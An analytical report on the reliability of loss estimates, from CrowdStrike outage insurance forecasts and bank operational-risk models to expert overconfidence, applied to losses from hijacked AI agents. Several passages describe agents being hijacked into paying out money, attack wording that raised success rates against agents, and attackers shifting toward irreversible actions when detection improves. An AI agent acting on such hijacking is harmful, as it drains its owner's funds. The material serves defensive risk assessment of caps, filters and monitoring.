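Howden Re's 4.0% may be a modelled figure, so it is weaker evidence than a count of claims. Artemis reported that the data firm PCS planned to compile an industry total from insurers, which would be a better check. On present evidence, the estimates from modelling firms and brokers were of the right order of magnitude but may have been somewhat too high. The figure Fitch cited was at least about eight times Howden Re's. A Fitch director nevertheless told NBC Philadelphia that "the modeling largely got it right", though he was still expecting the losses to arrive when he said it.

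Forecasts for single insurers are harder to check. An analyst at Berenberg expected the outage to cost Beazley $80 million to $120 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Beazley’s CrowdStrike loss could be $80mn-$120mn*. In March 2025, Beazley reported no major impact from the previous year's smaller cyber catastrophes, and its cyber claims and expenses came to 68% of premiums (MarketBeat's *Beazley H2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). A company with profits of over $1.4 billion might not call $100 million major, so the report doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

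The estimates of total loss have been tested much less. Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for 500 companies is nearly twice the top of Cyence's range, so either at least one estimate was badly wrong or they counted different things. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its own cost at $500 million, which would be 58% of the $860 million Parametrix estimated for air travel. That share is possible because Delta was hit unusually hard, but one company's figure can't verify the total.

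Even a perfect estimate of the insured loss would be little help in estimating the total. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total loss. Guy Carpenter explains that many policies pay for lost business only after a wait of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had recovered by then. That share can't be applied to other events. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that payouts cover nearly 70% of incident costs for smaller companies with cyber insurance.

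The estimators also had an easier job than someone estimating the loss from a future hijacking, because they knew that the event had happened, how quickly the fix had come and that no attacker was involved. Even so, Guy Carpenter had to adapt scenarios written for other events, because some modelling firms' catalogues contained only malicious events. Coalition cut its upper figure from $960 million to $270 million by lowering one assumption, the share of systems affected. The Jaguar Land Rover estimate depended in the same way on the date of full recovery, and the simulated market crashes depended on how long agents took to decide.

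None of this tests the models' estimates of rare disasters. Howden Re calculates that if the CrowdStrike outage and NotPetya, the costliest malicious cyber event so far, had happened in the same year, its model would class the combined loss as a 1-in-8-year loss. By its figures, no year from 2017 to 2024 was that bad. If the model is right, there was a 34% chance of eight years without such a loss, so the record is consistent with it. Insurers base their capital on the 1-in-200-year loss, and eight years of data provide almost no evidence about how likely that is. Even if it were ten times as likely, there would still have been a 66% chance of eight years without one.

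### What happened to the banks' models

Under the Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, which covers fraud, human error, faulty systems and legal claims. The models combined a bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios written by staff and an assessment of the bank's controls. The capital had to cover a year's losses in all but one year in a thousand.

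Banks rarely published their scenarios, so outsiders can't compare each one with what followed. The indirect evidence is discouraging. In data the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2009, a typical bank with its own model held capital equal to about 11% of its gross income, while the simplest standard formula required 15%. Large legal costs followed over the next decade. Lloyds Banking Group set aside £3.2 billion in 2011 for customers who had been mis-sold payment protection insurance, and by the end of 2019 the total in its accounts had reached about £22 billion, roughly seven times as much. The 2011 figure was an accounting provision, not a scenario, and such provisions aren't meant to cover the worst case, but Lloyds already had the sales records and the first complaints when it made the estimate.

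The Basel Committee proposed abolishing the internal models in 2016 and replaced them in its final reforms of December 2017. It said the models were too complex and banks' methods varied too much for their results to be compared. It did not say that particular scenarios had failed. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes a related weakness, that small changes in the data dramatically changed the modelled capital. The new standard formula uses a bank's income and, in most versions, its past losses, but not scenarios.

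Banks could hardly have learned enough from experience to correct their models in time. If a bank's model had labelled a 1-in-100-year loss as a 1-in-1,000-year loss, the bank would still have had a 90% chance of going ten years without a larger loss.

An insurer estimating the worst 1% of losses from hijacked agents faces the same problem with less data. The owner of a single agent may be better off than the banks were, because losses from a payment agent can be capped, unlike legal claims.

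### How often experts' ranges contain the answer

Most of the evidence on experts' ranges comes from general-knowledge questions, where researchers can check the answers. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside about four in ten of these ranges, when it should have fallen outside only one in fifty. After participants saw their results and tried again, it still fell outside about one in five. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

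Credentials don't reliably show which cyber security specialists estimate well. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of Expert Judgement and Their Significance*, compared 271 people's answers in four surveys with known results. Neither experience nor self-declared expertise correlated significantly with accuracy. Agreement with the other experts did, with a correlation of about 0.4, though experts can also agree on a wrong answer.

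Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) are more hopeful, saying in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* that about half a day of practice can teach most people to give realistic 90% ranges. Hubbard sells such training. It is worth doing, but it can't replace data, because the practice questions have answers that people can look up, while hijackings are too rare to provide regular feedback. Someone who has learned to give a wide enough range for the length of a river may still not foresee how a thief will use an agent's permissions.

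Overconfidence does much less harm if the loss has a hard cap. Suppose the invented 90% range from the earlier simulation, $5,000 to $500,000 per incident, in fact contains the loss only half the time:

| | Range is right 90% of the time | Range is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss without a cap | $133,000 | $17 million |
| Mean loss with a $200,000 cap | $78,000 | $91,000 |

The $17 million estimate is not credible because almost all of it comes from extreme losses that the lognormal distribution allows. An uncapped average is therefore of little use when the experts might be overconfident.

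### Errors that recur

Analysts often start from a famous case. Guy Carpenter argues that cyber insurers had prepared for one huge catastrophe, while five mid-sized events occurred between May 2023 and July 2024. Beazley told investors that the market expected to lose over $3 billion on claims about tracking pixels, the code that records what visitors do on a website. That is almost five times Howden Re's figure for the much better-known CrowdStrike outage. For agents, starting from the $174,000 in Grok's wallet or the C$812 that Air Canada paid would be just as arbitrary, because neither sum is related to what another company's agent can access.

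Estimates also tend to leave out costs that arrive late. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) warns that cyber losses increasingly consist of claims by third parties, which take longer to appear. An estimate checked after three months may therefore seem accurate only because the lawsuits haven't started.

Another common mistake is to assume that controls always work. CrowdStrike's software was a control that companies had installed to prevent losses. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* points out that precautions against most risks may create exposure to a large shared failure. In an invented example, an attacker takes $50,000 when a $50,000 cap holds and $200,000 when it fails, which happens one time in ten. The average loss is $65,000, and the worst case is the same as without the cap.

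Past attack rates are an unreliable guide to future losses because attackers respond to defences. In CAISI's tests, new attack wording raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Attackers can also change what they do after a successful hijacking. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, better detection leads an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to put more of it into irreversible actions, so the past mix of reversible and irreversible payments may not hold once an owner adds detection. Detection also becomes less valuable as attackers improve, whereas removing a dangerous tool from the agent protects against stronger attackers too.

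Financial interest can bias a loss estimate downward, as when a company wants to reassure its investors, or upward, as when it sells protection. Beazley's chief executive gave a higher estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage than the modellers did. He also expected the outage to slow the fall in insurance prices, which would help Beazley. That is a reason to check how he got the number, though it doesn't show that he exaggerated.

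### A saving that follows from an assumption

SatGate's *AI Agent Runaway Spend Benchmark* is a clear example of a result contained in its assumptions. SatGate sells software that limits what agents can spend. Its benchmark, dated April 2026, covers agents that get stuck in loops and keep making paid calls to other services. This is malfunction and not manipulation, but the formula is much like the one for a hijacked agent:

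cost = agents × calls per minute × fanout × minutes × cost per call

Fanout is the number of further calls that each call sets off. Without SatGate's product, the loop runs until someone detects it. With the product, it runs for five minutes, a figure that SatGate's *AI Agent Runaway Spend Benchmark Scenarios* (2026) lists as an assumption. Everything except the minutes is the same in both cases and cancels out:

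share saved = 1 − 5 / detection delay in minutes

A 60-minute delay always saves 92%, whether the calls cost 12 cents or 12 dollars. The table compares the published savings with two alternatives, a stop after 15 minutes and a hard cap of $100 per incident.

| Scenario | Cost without control | Detection delay | Saved with 5-minute stop | Saved with 15-minute stop | Saved with $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
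| One coding agent | $49 | 45 min | 89% | 67% | 0% |
| Repeated tool calls | $2,074 | 60 min | 92% | 75% | 95% |
| Support agents | $4,320 | 90 min | 94% | 83% | 98% |
| Research agents | $7,500 | 30 min | 83% | 50% | 99% |
| Background agents | $5,760 | 120 min | 96% | 88% | 98% |

The cap is closer to the budget check before each call that SatGate describes. A budget limits spending rather than time, so it would never stop the coding agent but would stop the research agents after 24 seconds. The research agents benefit most from the cap, although they benefit least from the five-minute stop.

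SatGate also concludes that detection delay dominates the cost. That doesn't follow from its formula, in which doubling any of the five inputs doubles the cost. In SatGate's scenarios, the most expensive incident has the shortest delay. The company says that real workloads will differ and that the point is how cost grows with time and fanout. That is a reasonable argument for having some limit, but the percentages don't strengthen it.

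### Ranking controls when the total is uncertain

The best defence of scenario estimates is that a company can often use them to compare controls without knowing the total loss. Nagaraj and Lee defend their work similarly, saying its contribution is the structure of the results, not the numbers.

An uncertain input doesn't change how options rank if it affects them all equally. Suppose the owner of the bill-paying agent can halve either the time to stop it or the $200,000 exposure. The agent needs 100 minutes to empty the account. Halving the time is better if the agent would otherwise run for less than that, and halving the exposure is better if it would run for longer. The yearly chance of a hijacking doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies both losses. The recovery rate and the secondary costs don't change it either, as long as they are the same under both options.

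The ranking reverses at a stopping time of 100 minutes, so a company can rely on it only if it knows whether its own time is above or below that. If stopping times follow the exponential distribution used earlier, the reversal comes at a mean of about 82 minutes. A company that normally needs 20 minutes can safely choose faster monitoring, while one that needs five hours would do better to lower its exposure. A company whose best guess is between one and two hours needs a better estimate before it chooses.

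Comparing a filter with a cap is harder because a filter's success depends on the attacker. In the 60-minute attack, the company loses $90,000 after recoveries and another $30,000 in secondary costs. The table shows the average loss per attack that would have succeeded without either control (all figures are invented).

| Control | Average loss | Loss when an attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $120,000 |
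| $50,000 cap | $67,500 | $67,500 |
| Filter that stops 70% of attacks | $36,000 | $120,000 |
| Filter that stops 50% | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Filter that stops 20% | $96,000 | $120,000 |

The filter has the lower average loss if it stops more than 44% of attacks. If its 70% success rate comes from a fixed list of old attacks and four in five new ones get through, the cap is better. Leaving out secondary costs can also reverse the ranking. Without them, the average loss is $45,000 with a filter that stops 50% of attacks and $37,500 with the cap, so the cap wrongly looks better. The cap limits the theft, but the company still has to pay for an investigation. For a company that worries mainly about its worst case, the cap is the better choice whichever filter it is offered.

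Scenarios are also useful for setting the cap. A company that can afford to lose $50,000 can limit its agent to that amount without estimating how often attacks will happen, as long as the cap covers every way money can leave.

The total matters again when the company decides whether to buy a control. The 70% filter saves $84,000 per attack that would have succeeded. That averages $1,680 a year if one such attack comes every 50 years, and $16,800 a year if one comes every five. At $5,000 a year, the filter costs more than it saves in the first case and less in the second, although its place in the ranking is the same.

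### Checks for a reader

- Find out whose loss the figure counts, over what period, and whether it is before or after recoveries and insurance.
- Write out the formula and cancel whatever appears on both sides of a comparison. If only one assumed number is left, the result is that assumption.
- Change the least certain input to a worse but believable value, and see whether the recommended control is still the best one.
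- Let each control fail one time in ten.
- Check whether the attack success rate comes from people who were trying to beat this particular defence, and whether someone has mistaken it for a yearly frequency.
- If the estimate has no line for investigation, downtime and claims, treat it as a minimum.
- Treat an untrained expert's 90% range as if it might be right only half the time. If that changes the average enormously, look for a hard cap before looking for a better expert.
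- See who made the estimate and what they sell.
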